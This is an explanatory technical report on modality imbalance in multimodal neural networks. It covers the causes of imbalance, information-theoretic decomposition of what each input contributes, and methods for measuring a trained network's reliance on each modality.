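# Modality Imbalance in Multimodal Neural Networks: Why a Model Leans on One Input, and When That Is a Fault

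## Multimodal networks and what it means to lean on one input

A multimodal neural network makes one prediction from two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as images, audio, text or blood test results. A program that answers questions about a photograph, for example, needs both the photograph and the question. Two kinds of image can also be separate modalities, as when doctors look for the same cancer in X-ray and ultrasound images. Researchers decide by convention where one modality ends and the next begins. Video studies often count colour frames and optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves) as two modalities, although both come from the same camera. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, used as many as 23 modalities from the UK Biobank, a health study with nearly half a million participants. They call the line between modalities and groups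 of features within one modality "largely semantic".

Training often leaves a multimodal network dependent on one input and hardly affected by the other. This is usually called modality imbalance, a term that covers three different conditions. A network can have one of them without losing accuracy, though much of the literature treats imbalance as a defect to repair.

### The parts of a multimodal network

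For example, a network might receive the sound and picture from a short clip of an actor speaking a sentence and have to name the emotion. CREMA-D, a public dataset for this task, contains 7,442 clips with six emotion labels, including anger and fear.

An encoder turns a raw input into features, a list of numbers that should keep the information relevant to the label. In the CREMA-D experiments of Rheude and colleagues, the audio encoder takes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and the video encoder takes frames of the clip. Both encoders are ResNets, a standard design for recognising images. A fusion step combines the two lists, most simply by writing one after the other, and a classifier turns the combined list into one score per emotion. With audio features hₐ and video features hᵥ, a one-layer classifier computes the scores s = Wₐhₐ + Wᵥhᵥ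 + b, where training sets the values of Wₐ, Wᵥ and b. Finally, a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the right emotion gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and an even guess among six emotions gives 1.8. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting every weight w in the network. It works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a little in the direction that lowers L. The new value of w is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Training repeats this over many batches of clips.

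A joint network trains both encoders and the classifier together on a single loss, so every update to either encoder comes from the same error. A unimodal network has one encoder and receives only one modality from the start.

Designers can fuse the two streams at three depths. Early fusion joins them at the input, where the programmer lines up each video frame with the sound from the same instant, stacks the numbers, and trains one encoder on the stack. Intermediate fusion keeps two encoders but connects their middle layers. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, used a version in which a small module between matching layers uses an averaged summary of both streams to set how much to amplify or damp each channel in either encoder. In the emotion task, a trembling voice could then strengthen the video channels that respond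 to the mouth. Late fusion runs each encoder to its end and combines the features just before the output. Much of the evidence on imbalance comes from late fusion, partly because an experimenter can take out and test each modality's features separately, whereas an early-fusion network has no separate video encoder to take out.

### More inputs, worse results

In principle, adding an input should not make a network worse. Suppose someone has trained a good audio-only network for the emotion task. A late-fusion network can reproduce its scores exactly by copying the audio weights and setting Wᵥ to zero, so that the video has no effect. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) argue in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that the solutions open to the joint network include every single-input solution, so a well-optimised joint network should match or beat the best unimodal one.

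They then tested this on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos of 400 human actions, and found the opposite for every combination of inputs. The figures are the percentages of validation videos for which the network's top guess was right.

| Inputs to the joint network | Joint network | Best unimodal network |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and colour frames | 71.4 | 72.6 (colour frames) |
| Colour frames and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (colour frames) |
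| Audio and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (colour frames) |

This does not refute the set argument, which establishes only that a good setting of the weights exists. The argument does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach that setting, and it applies to the training videos, while accuracy matters on new ones. The joint networks of Wang and colleagues almost always scored higher than the unimodal ones on the training videos and lower on the validation videos, which is a sign of overfitting. The usual remedies helped little. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, the network using audio and colour frames scored 0.3 points above the one using colour frames alone. With fusion in the middle layers it scored 0.2 points above, and with pre-training or early stopping it still scored below. Wang and colleagues also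 note that the comparison does not apply to some tasks, such as deciding whether a soundtrack is in step with a video, because no single modality is enough to do them.

Researchers had already found a related problem in visual question answering, where a network receives a photograph and a written question about it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that much of the standard dataset could be answered without looking at the photographs. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Part of the cause was that people wrote the questions with the picture in front of them, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

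A network that received only the question reached 48.2% on this dataset, against 60.4% for the best network that also received the picture. Goyal and colleagues built a balanced version by asking workers to pick, from 24 similar photographs, one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. When networks trained on the old data were tested on the new, the best joint network fell to 54.2% and the question-only network to 41.4%. The two drops are nearly equal, 6.1 and 6.8 points, so the picture added about twelve points on either dataset. The joint networks therefore did use the image, and the balanced data removed part of the score that had come from the wording of the question.

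In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the test harder by redividing the questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For "what sport" questions, for example, the most frequent answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The same joint network dropped from 61.0% to 34.4%, and a question-only network from 48.2% to 20.2%. The joint network dropped by a similar amount when the balanced dataset was redivided in the same way, from 59.7% to 36.3%. These drops probably overstate how little the joint network used the pictures, because the new division makes the usually helpful habit of favouring common answers misleading, and even a network that sensibly combined that habit with a blurry picture would lose accuracy. They do show that the network depended heavily on the question, which was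 not apparent from its good score on ordinary test data.

The Kinetics result has held up in part. When Rheude and colleagues re-implemented 19 fusion methods and tuned them all the same way on nine datasets, none reliably beat a simple late-fusion network. The late-fusion network had a 0.53 probability of beating the best unimodal network by more than one point, and a 0.41 probability of losing to it by more than one point. On CREMA-D, the joint network reached 67.2%, compared with 60.8% for audio alone and 31.9% for video alone. On CMU-MOSI, a set of clips in which speakers give opinions, text alone reached 40.8%, but the joint network of text, audio and video reached only 32.3%. The best single modality had the higher average score on six of the nine datasets, though several of those margins were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment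 Analysis* and *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, both from late 2026, still report that joint networks often do worse than unimodal ones.

### Three conditions under one name

A trained network's reliance on a modality is how much its predictions change when someone removes or scrambles that modality. Reliance is unequal when one modality affects the predictions far more than the other. Wu and colleagues found very unequal reliance in a network that recognises hand gestures from a colour image and a depth image. Adding the depth image accounted for 63% of the colour branch's accuracy, while adding the colour image accounted for only 1% of the depth branch's accuracy.

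An under-trained encoder is a fault in one part of the network. One can test for it by freezing the joint network's encoder, training a linear classifier on its features, and comparing the accuracy with that of a classifier trained the same way on a unimodal network's encoder. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*. On VGG-Sound, a set of videos with sound, the joint network's video encoder gave 15.6% accuracy, against 23.2% for its unimodal counterpart. The gap was much smaller for the audio encoder, at 43.4% against 45.2%. On UCF101, a set of human-action videos, the optical-flow encoder gave 48.1% against 75.0%.

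The remaining condition is joint accuracy below what the data allow. Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy on a real dataset, so researchers compare the joint network with a unimodal one. A joint network that is less accurate than a unimodal one certainly meets the condition, as the Kinetics networks did. The CREMA-D network was more accurate by over six points, but that doesn't rule the condition out, because a better joint network may exist that nobody has trained.

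Common methods for correcting modality imbalance strengthen the weaker encoder during training. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that these methods do not address how much the finished network depends on each modality when it makes a prediction.

Four imagined versions of the emotion task show how far the conditions come apart.

Suppose the camera points at a blank wall. The video carries no information, so the best possible network makes no use of it, and reliance is as unequal as it can be. This imbalance is not a fault, because the joint accuracy is as high as the data permit. The video encoder is also no worse than its unimodal counterpart, since a video-only network would guess right one time in six too. The same logic applies to less extreme cases. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue from an analysis of bias and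 variance that equal dependence on the modalities is not the best setting in general.

In another case, the voice and the face each reveal the emotion completely. During training the network learns the voice, the loss falls almost to zero, and the video encoder barely changes. The network is right on every ordinary test clip. If the microphone breaks, its accuracy drops to about one in six, although a video-only network would have scored 100%. This network relies unequally on its inputs and has an under-trained encoder, but it has lost no joint accuracy. Scrambling one input at a time cannot distinguish it from the network with the blank wall, because in both cases scrambling the video makes no difference and scrambling the audio sharply lowers accuracy. Only a comparison with a video-only network can distinguish them.

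An encoder can also be under-trained when the network relies equally on both inputs. Suppose a network must identify four equally common emotions from voice and face. Anger is loud without a smile, joy is loud with a smile, sadness is quiet without a smile, and contentment is quiet with a smile. Loudness and smiling are easy to learn and together identify the emotion, but each modality also contains a subtler cue, the melody of the voice or a movement of the eyebrows, that identifies it alone. A joint network can learn only loudness and smiling, reach a perfect score and stop learning. If either input is removed, its accuracy drops to 50%, so it relies on both equally. Yet each of its encoders is far worse than that of a unimodal network, which would have had to learn the subtle cue and would have reached 100%.

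The last version loses accuracy but meets neither of the other conditions. In this version, each clip is labeled sincere or sarcastic, and the speaker is sarcastic exactly when voice and face disagree. All four combinations of cheerful and gloomy are equally common. Neither modality alone predicts the label, so a unimodal network scores 50% and no encoder can be worse than that. A late-fusion network that only adds an audio contribution to a video contribution cannot represent disagreement. Its loss is lowest when it gives both labels a probability of one half on every clip, so it relies on neither input and stays at 50% accuracy, although 100% is possible.

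Even deciding which modality a network should rely on takes care. *PDMP* (2026), which argues that networks perform worse when they learn too little from their strongest modality, treats video as the stronger input on CREMA-D. Rheude and colleagues found that audio was almost twice as accurate as video. How the clips were divided may explain some of this disagreement. Several published methods were tested on actors who also appeared in the training data, and their final networks were chosen by test score. When Rheude and colleagues re-ran two of these methods with separate actors and a separate validation set, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for one and from 76.6% to 65.9% for the other.

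### The names in use

Papers on imbalance use at least five other names for it, often interchangeably. "Unimodal bias" is used in the question-answering work and stresses unequal reliance, particularly on a shortcut. *RUBi* (2019) uses it for statistical regularities in the question that let a network answer without the image. "Modality underutilization" also refers to reliance, but focuses on the neglected input. Makino et al. (2023), in *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling*, attribute it to correlations that arise by accident when data is scarce.

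The term "greedy learning" covers both a network's reliance on one modality and a proposed explanation of how training produces it. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that a joint network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn the others. Du and colleagues use "modality laziness" for the under-trained encoder, but their theorem also applies the term to a joint network that learns fewer features in total and to one that is less accurate on new examples.

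In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "modality competition" for a mechanism that leaves encoders under-trained. They prove that when a simplified two-input network is trained jointly, only some of its encoders learn good features, and the random starting weights help determine which. They also trained a network to classify products from a picture and a text, then tested its image encoder alone. Its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only network had classified fairly well.

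"Imbalance" is the least precise of these terms. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Huang and Wei explain it as the dominance of the modality that is easier to learn. Their example is a video labeled "bus" in which the bus is clearly visible but the soundtrack is mostly street noise. Dominance there could mean unequal reliance, an under-trained audio encoder, or both. Huang and Wei also describe the dominance of text in multimodal language models as imbalance, and they ask whether pursuing balance always helps.

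### The modality gap

Modality imbalance is different from the modality gap, which is a distance between image and text embeddings in models such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point on a sphere of radius one. Contrastive training pulls an image and its own caption together and pushes the image away from the other captions in the batch. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that images and captions occupy two separate regions of the sphere, although this training might be expected to mix them. They measured the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which is 0.82 in CLIP.

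Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to initialization. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two such encoders have different cones even when they receive exactly the same data. Contrastive training then preserves the separation. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) started training without a gap and saw one appear anyway. They hold that the main cause is an "information imbalance", in that a photograph contains much that its caption leaves out. The term describes the data, not how much a network relies on each input. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and the contrastive loss itself.

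The gap and reliance are independent, as the emotion network shows. If its audio and video features have the same length, we can measure the distance between their averages. If we then add a fixed list of numbers c to every video feature list and subtract Wᵥc from the constant b in the classifier, every prediction stays the same, including those on scrambled video. But we can make the distance between the averages as large as we like by choosing c.

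## How the answer can be divided between two inputs

Whether relying more on one input hurts a network depends on how much information each input carries about the label, and how much of that information the other input also carries. Information theory measures both amounts in bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a value before anyone has seen it. If a label Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over all values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally common emotions has two. If 90% of clips show anger and 10% show joy, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "anger" is usually correct.

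The mutual information between the label Y and an input X is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about the label. It equals I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains. Suppose two of the four emotions are loud and two are quiet. Hearing whether a voice is loud or quiet leaves two candidates, so the uncertainty falls from two bits to one, and the mutual information is one bit. The cross-entropy loss uses the same logarithm with a different base, so researchers can estimate information from the losses of trained networks.

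### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several inputs give together into separate parts. For two inputs, their method, partial information decomposition, has four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either input gives on its own. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one input gives. S is synergistic information, which appears only when someone sees both inputs together. A single input therefore gives its unique part and the redundant part:

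I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

The data determine the left-hand sides of these three equations, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. Combining the equations gives R − S = I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂), so the data determine only the difference between redundancy and synergy. Adding half a bit to both and subtracting half a bit from each unique part leaves every equation true. Fixing all four values therefore requires a further definition. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one.

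Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, proposed the definition of unique information that later became common in work on multimodal datasets. An input has unique information if there is some choice, with some set of rewards, in which a person who sees only that input would do better on average than a person who sees only the other one. Because neither person sees both inputs, unique information should depend only on how each input alone relates to the label. The same then holds for redundancy, and only synergy depends on which inputs occur together.

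To put a number on synergy, let P be the real joint distribution of the label and the two inputs. Let Q be any distribution with the same single-input relations, so that Q(x₁, y) = P(x₁, y) and Q(x₂, y) = P(x₂, y). Then

S = I_P(Y; X₁, X₂) − min_Q I_Q(Y; X₁, X₂)

Suppose a researcher has a set of labelled voices and a separate set of labelled faces, but no clip with both. Many joint distributions of voice, face and label fit those two sets. The minimum is the least information that voice and face together give about the label under any of these distributions, and synergy is whatever the real pair gives beyond that.

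### Four tiny tasks

Let A and B be independent fair bits, like two coin tosses.

In the same-bit task, the label is A and both inputs are copies of A. Each input alone gives one bit of information about the label, and so does the pair. The second input adds nothing to the first, so U₂ + S = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. The one bit is therefore entirely redundant, and neither input has unique information.

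In the partial-and-complete task, the label consists of both bits, A and B. The first input contains both, and the second contains only A. The first input therefore gives two bits of information about the label, the second gives one, and the two together give two. Again the second input adds nothing to the first, so U₂ and S are zero. The shared bit A is redundant, and B is unique to the first input.

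In the exclusive-or (XOR) task, the first input is A, the second is B, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The earlier sarcasm example has this form, since the speaker is sarcastic exactly when voice and face disagree. Either input alone leaves the label at even odds, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole bit is synergy. Bertschinger's formula gives the same result. One distribution Q that fits the single-input data consists of three independent coin flips, one for each input and one for the label. The two inputs together give 1 bit of information about the label in the XOR task and none under Q, so the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

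Complementary parts are harder to classify. The label again consists of both bits, but the first input is A and the second is B. The four emotions from the earlier example work this way if loudness and smiling are the only cues. Each input gives one bit and the pair gives two, so R − S = 0. The equations allow one unique bit in each input with no redundancy or synergy, one redundant bit and one synergistic bit with nothing unique, or any mixture of the two.

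Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) prove in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that all definitions of the division without negative parts agree when one input gives no information alone or adds none to the other. XOR meets the first condition, and same-bit and partial-and-complete tasks meet the second. Tasks in which the inputs hold complementary parts of the answer meet neither.

### The dispute over complementary parts

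Williams and Beer define redundancy by asking how much each input reveals about one particular value of the label, taking the smaller amount, and averaging over the values:

R = Σ p(y) min I(Y = y; Xᵢ)

Here I(Y = y; Xᵢ) is the average drop in surprise at the value y, where an event with probability p has surprise log₂(1/p). The label (0, 0) has probability 1/4, so its surprise is two bits. Seeing A = 0 raises its probability to 1/2 and lowers its surprise to one bit, and seeing B = 0 does the same. The smaller drop is therefore one bit, and by symmetry it is one bit for the other three labels too. This gives R = 1, which leaves no unique information and S = 2 − 1 = 1.

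In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) objected that A and B are independent, so they cannot contain the same information. The formula compares only how much information each input gives about the label. One input reveals the first half of the label and the other reveals the second half, but the formula treats this information as redundant because the halves are the same size. Harder and colleagues proposed that when the label is just a copy of the two inputs, redundancy should equal the mutual information between those inputs, which is zero here.

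Bertschinger's definition meets that requirement. If the label is (0, 1), the first input must be 0 and the second must be 1. The single-input data therefore determine how the inputs pair up, and the only admissible Q is P itself. The minimum is then the full two bits, synergy is zero, and each input has one unique bit. (A table of examples in the same paper lists one bit of synergy for this task, which contradicts the paper's own proof.) The result also fits the decision test, since someone rewarded for naming A would want the first input, and someone rewarded for naming B would want the second.

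Renaming the labels should not change how much information anything gives about them, a point that Liardi and colleagues discuss. This gives the older reading some appeal, because if the four labels are called anger, joy, sadness and contentment, they no longer have a visible first and second half, and each input simply cuts four candidates to two. But Bertschinger's result also holds after the renaming, since the voice still separates anger and joy from sadness and contentment, and the face still does not.

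From here on, this report uses "unique" and "synergistic" in Bertschinger's sense, so complementary parts contain two bits of unique information and no synergy. This definition distinguishes tasks where a network can read each input on its own from tasks like XOR, where it must compute something from both.

It distinguishes these cases less well when the inputs are noisy. Suppose voice and face each indicate a two-way label correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Van Santen and colleagues calculate that each gives 0.53 bits of information about the label and the pair gives 0.74. Under Bertschinger's definition, 0.53 of these bits are redundant and 0.21 are synergistic. Yet the second input only adds more evidence about the label, and a network can make full use of it by adding up the evidence from both inputs. Some synergy in a real dataset therefore doesn't prove that the task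 resembles XOR.

### What a perfect predictor must do with each input

The table gives the four parts in bits, then the best accuracy a predictor can reach by guessing or with one input. With both inputs, a predictor can reach 100% on every task.

| Task | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Guessing | First input only | Second input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
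| Partial and complete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Complementary parts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the same-bit task, a perfect predictor can read either input and ignore the other. On the partial-and-complete task, it must read B from the first input but can read A from either, so it doesn't need the second input. Relying on the second input alone would halve its accuracy. With complementary parts, it must read both inputs, but it can decode them separately, and learning to read just one doubles accuracy from 25% to 50%. XOR also requires both inputs, but learning to read one doesn't improve accuracy until the predictor combines it with the other.

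In general, ignoring the second input loses I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) = U₂ + S bits, so relying entirely on the first input loses nothing exactly when U₂ and S are both zero. This rule holds whichever definition is used, because the data determine the sum U₂ + S. For complementary parts, the sum is 1 + 0 under Bertschinger's definition and 0 + 1 under Williams and Beer's.

Losing the information in a second input does not always reduce accuracy. It does when the two inputs together determine the label, because some uncertainty remains without the second input and the best guess must sometimes be wrong. When the label is noisy, the second input may change only how confident the predictor should be. In the example of the two 90% sources, both are right on 81% of clips and they disagree on 18%. A predictor that follows them when they agree and picks either one when they disagree is right on 81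 + 9 = 90% of clips, the same as with one source.

These limits apply to the best possible predictor on intact data. A trained network can fall short of them on any of the four tasks.

### Estimating the parts on real datasets

For a tiny task, one can list every combination of inputs and label with its probability. This is impossible for photographs, because almost no photograph occurs twice. Liang, Cheng and colleagues therefore built two estimators of Bertschinger's four parts in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023).

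The first method, CVX, clusters the features of each modality, replaces each input with its cluster number, and counts how often each pair of clusters occurs with each label. An optimisation program then searches the admissible distributions for the Q that leaves the label most uncertain given both inputs. This Q also gives the minimum in the synergy formula. CVX can handle roughly a hundred clusters and a hundred labels.

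The second, BATCH, is for inputs that do not cluster easily, such as video, audio and medical time series. It starts with a separate classifier for each input and uses the predicted probabilities to estimate how each input alone relates to the label. Another network then takes a batch of examples and scores every pairing of one example's first input with another's second input, once for each label. BATCH rescales these scores repeatedly so that they agree with the two classifiers. It adjusts the network by gradient steps to maximize redundancy minus synergy, then calculates the four parts from the result.

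Both estimators, CVX and BATCH, gave exact answers on small logical tasks, including XOR. On artificial data with many features, they correctly identified the largest part but got the amounts wrong. For one dataset designed to contain only synergy, about 0.56 bits of it, CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy, and BATCH estimated 0.15 and 0.11. Their results on real data are therefore better evidence of which part is largest than of how large it is.

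| Dataset | Task | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Recognise a digit from an image and a sound | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Judge a speaker's sentiment | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MIMIC | Predict outcomes from hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ENRICO | Classify app screens | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
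| VQA 2.0 | Answer questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about artificial scenes | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 |

The unique information in AV-MNIST is mostly in the image, and in CMU-MOSEI it is mostly in the language. To check their estimates, Liang, Cheng and colleagues had three people rate each kind of information on 50 examples from each of six datasets. For four of the six, the kind rated highest was also the kind estimated to be largest. The exceptions were MUStARD and a humour dataset, where the raters often disagreed about whether the cue lay in the words alone or in the words and video together.

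The totals for the two question-answering datasets may be unreliable. For VQA 2.0, the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues, the four parts add up to 6.58 bits, enough to single out one answer among about 96. Cluster numbers keep few details of a photograph, so they are unlikely to determine the answer that well. The total could be this high by accident. If most pairs of clusters occur only once in the data, each pair appears to determine its answer, and the estimator records that apparent certainty as synergy.

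### Which part dominates

Which of the four parts is largest varies between multimodal datasets, and can vary between pairs of modalities within one dataset. *To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2026) reports the size of each part for every pair in CMU-MOSEI. Redundancy is largest for video and audio, at 0.116 bits, while the information unique to the text is largest for audio and text, at 0.248 bits. In MUStARD, synergy is largest for every pair.

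The choice of estimator can also change the answer. Fang and colleagues estimate only 0.005 bits of synergy for video and text in CMU-MOSEI, whereas *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) finds that synergy consistently dominates for the same pair. Incomplete data are another source of error. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical study in which correcting for missing modalities lowered the estimated unique diagnostic information in chest X-rays from 5% to 1.8%.

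The widest survey, *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025), measures accuracy instead of bits on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks of questions about images. It combines the votes of three multimodal language models under four conditions: the correct image and question, the image swapped for a random one, the question swapped, and both swapped. Swapping keeps each input realistic, whereas a blank image would be unlike anything the models had seen in training.

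Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs. One of them, POPE, has questions with both "yes" and "no" answers about the same images, so neither the image nor the question is enough alone. On many others, models scored well above chance with one input. With only the correct question, they scored about 35 points above chance on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 26 points above chance on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. With only the correct image, they scored 41 points above chance on MMBench, a general test. Several benchmarks whose designers had tried to remove shortcuts in the text had shortcuts in the image. Results also varied within benchmarks. On questions about COCO photographs, models given only the text scored barely above chance overall but did well on questions about the relative positions of objects.

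A score above chance with one input shows that R + U is above zero for that input, but not how much of the sum is R and how much is U. A score at chance is weaker evidence that R + U is zero, because the models may have missed a cue in the data. The multiple-choice format also matters because, as Madaan and colleagues note, a model can ignore the question and choose whichever answer option goes with the picture.

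An apparent conflict over MMBench may come from different choices about whether the answer options count as part of the text. A model that matches a picture to an option is using both inputs if the options count, but only the image if the text is just the question. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates the four parts from how models use their inputs, and places MMBench and POPE among the benchmarks driven by synergy. It finds that information unique to the language matters more on Reefknot and PMC-VQA. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) finds a similar division with 20 models and six benchmarks.

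## Measuring reliance by comparing single-modality and joint performance

Unequal reliance, an under-trained encoder and lost joint accuracy are properties of a trained network, unlike redundant, unique and synergistic information, which are properties of the data. Researchers look for these network properties by training several networks on the same data and comparing their accuracy.

### Four accuracies per modality

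For video in the emotion task, the unimodal accuracy is that of a network trained on video alone. The joint accuracy is that of the joint network on clips with both inputs, so it is the same for audio and video. The missing-modality accuracy is that of the joint network on clips with the audio removed, without retraining. The probe accuracy is that of a new linear classifier, the probe, trained on the joint network's frozen video features, as in the test for an under-trained encoder.

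| Comparison | A large positive difference means |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy minus accuracy with video removed | The network relies on video |
| Video-only network minus video probe | The joint network's video encoder is under-trained |
| Best unimodal network minus joint network | The joint network has lost accuracy |
| Video probe minus accuracy with audio removed | The video features hold information that the joint classifier does not use without audio |

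The video-only network should also end in a linear classifier. Otherwise its advantage over the probe may come from a better classifier rather than a better encoder. The video-only network's accuracy minus the joint network's accuracy with audio removed equals the shortfall from the joint network's encoder plus the shortfall from its classifier. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, call this sum the unimodal robustness gap.

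The four networks below are invented. Each chooses among six emotions, and in every case an audio-only network and an audio probe score 79%.

| Network | Both inputs | Video removed | Audio removed | Video-only network | Video probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| B | 80% | 78% | 30% | 65% | 33% |
| C | 80% | 78% | 30% | 65% | 64% |
| D | 80% | 78% | 30% | 88% | 60% |

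A missing-modality test gives the same result for all four networks: removing the video lowers accuracy by 2 points, and removing the audio lowers it by 50. In network A, the video contains little information about the emotion, so relying on audio is sensible. Network B has an under-trained video encoder, but it may not have lost any joint accuracy, because it may already classify from audio the clips that a better video encoder would get right. In network C, the video encoder is fine and the classifier is at fault, because it either gives the video little weight or fails when the audio is removed. Network D has an under-trained encoder and has certainly lost accuracy, since a video-only network beats it by 8 points.

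A joint network that beats the best unimodal network may still underuse its modalities. In *BalanceBenchmark*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained plain joint networks on seven datasets and beat the best unimodal network on six. On CREMA-D, the joint network scored 65.5%, against 59.4% for audio alone and 58.1% for video alone. Yet both modalities performed worse inside the joint network than on their own, and video's performance fell further.

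### Removing one input

Wu and colleagues built their measure for a network with two connected branches, each of which makes its own prediction. In their hand-gesture network, one branch reads the colour image and the other the depth image. The conditional utilization rate of depth given colour is

u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

where A is the accuracy of the colour branch while it receives information from the depth branch. A′ is its accuracy after the researchers replace the depth branch's summary, at every connection, with its average over the training data. On the hand-gesture data, the formula gives the two figures already mentioned, 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. If the colour branch were right on 80% of clips, a rate of 0.63 would mean that it fell to about 30% without depth.

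The difference between the two rates, here 0.62, measures imbalance. It varies between training runs, and averaged about 0.4 over 60 networks trained on the gesture data. Its possible range also depends on the task. With two equally common labels, a branch that loses all its information is still right half the time, so even a perfect branch cannot have a rate above 0.5.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, remove a modality by shuffling it among the test examples. To score a network's use of the image, they keep each question, attach the image from a random test example, and measure how far accuracy falls:

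P(image) = accuracy on true pairs − accuracy with shuffled images

This method doesn't require deciding what a blank image should look like. The drop in accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, so it is also reported as a fraction of the room for improvement, which is one minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a drop of 5 points is half of the 10 points available. To allow comparison between networks on one task, the drop is divided by each network's own accuracy.

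On the balanced question-answering data, the LXMERT network answered 69.0% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and 27.4% with shuffled questions, so it relied on both inputs, and somewhat more on the question.

The score was more revealing on the redivided version of the data, where common answers differ between training and test. The CSS method reached 57.9% accuracy there, against 52.2% for an older method, LMH. But on yes/no questions, shuffling the images lowered CSS's accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 13.3 for LMH. CSS adds artificial training examples, and Gat and colleagues suspected that these had only changed how often "yes" and "no" were correct for certain question openings. They trained LMH with CSS's examples but left every image and question unaltered. LMH then reached 57.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the change in answers.

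Xu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's result among its members. It takes every order in which the members could join and averages the improvement each one brings. Let v stand for the network's accuracy when it receives only the listed modalities. The share of audio is then

φ(audio) = ½ [v(audio) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(video)]

and imbalance is the absolute difference between the shares of audio and video. With three modalities, it is the average of the three pairwise differences. For two modalities the subtraction cancels most of the terms:

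|φ(audio) − φ(video)| = |v(audio) − v(video)|

The measure therefore reduces to the difference between the two missing-modality accuracies and does not depend on the joint accuracy. All four invented networks have an imbalance of 48 points. A network that solves XOR perfectly but guesses whenever an input is missing has an imbalance of zero, and so does a network that has learned nothing.

*MissBench* (2026) also tests a network under every pattern of missing inputs, but converts the results into an index from 0 (one modality dominates) to 1 (all contribute equally). A second index compares the sizes of the gradients reaching each modality during training, so it describes learning rather than the finished network.

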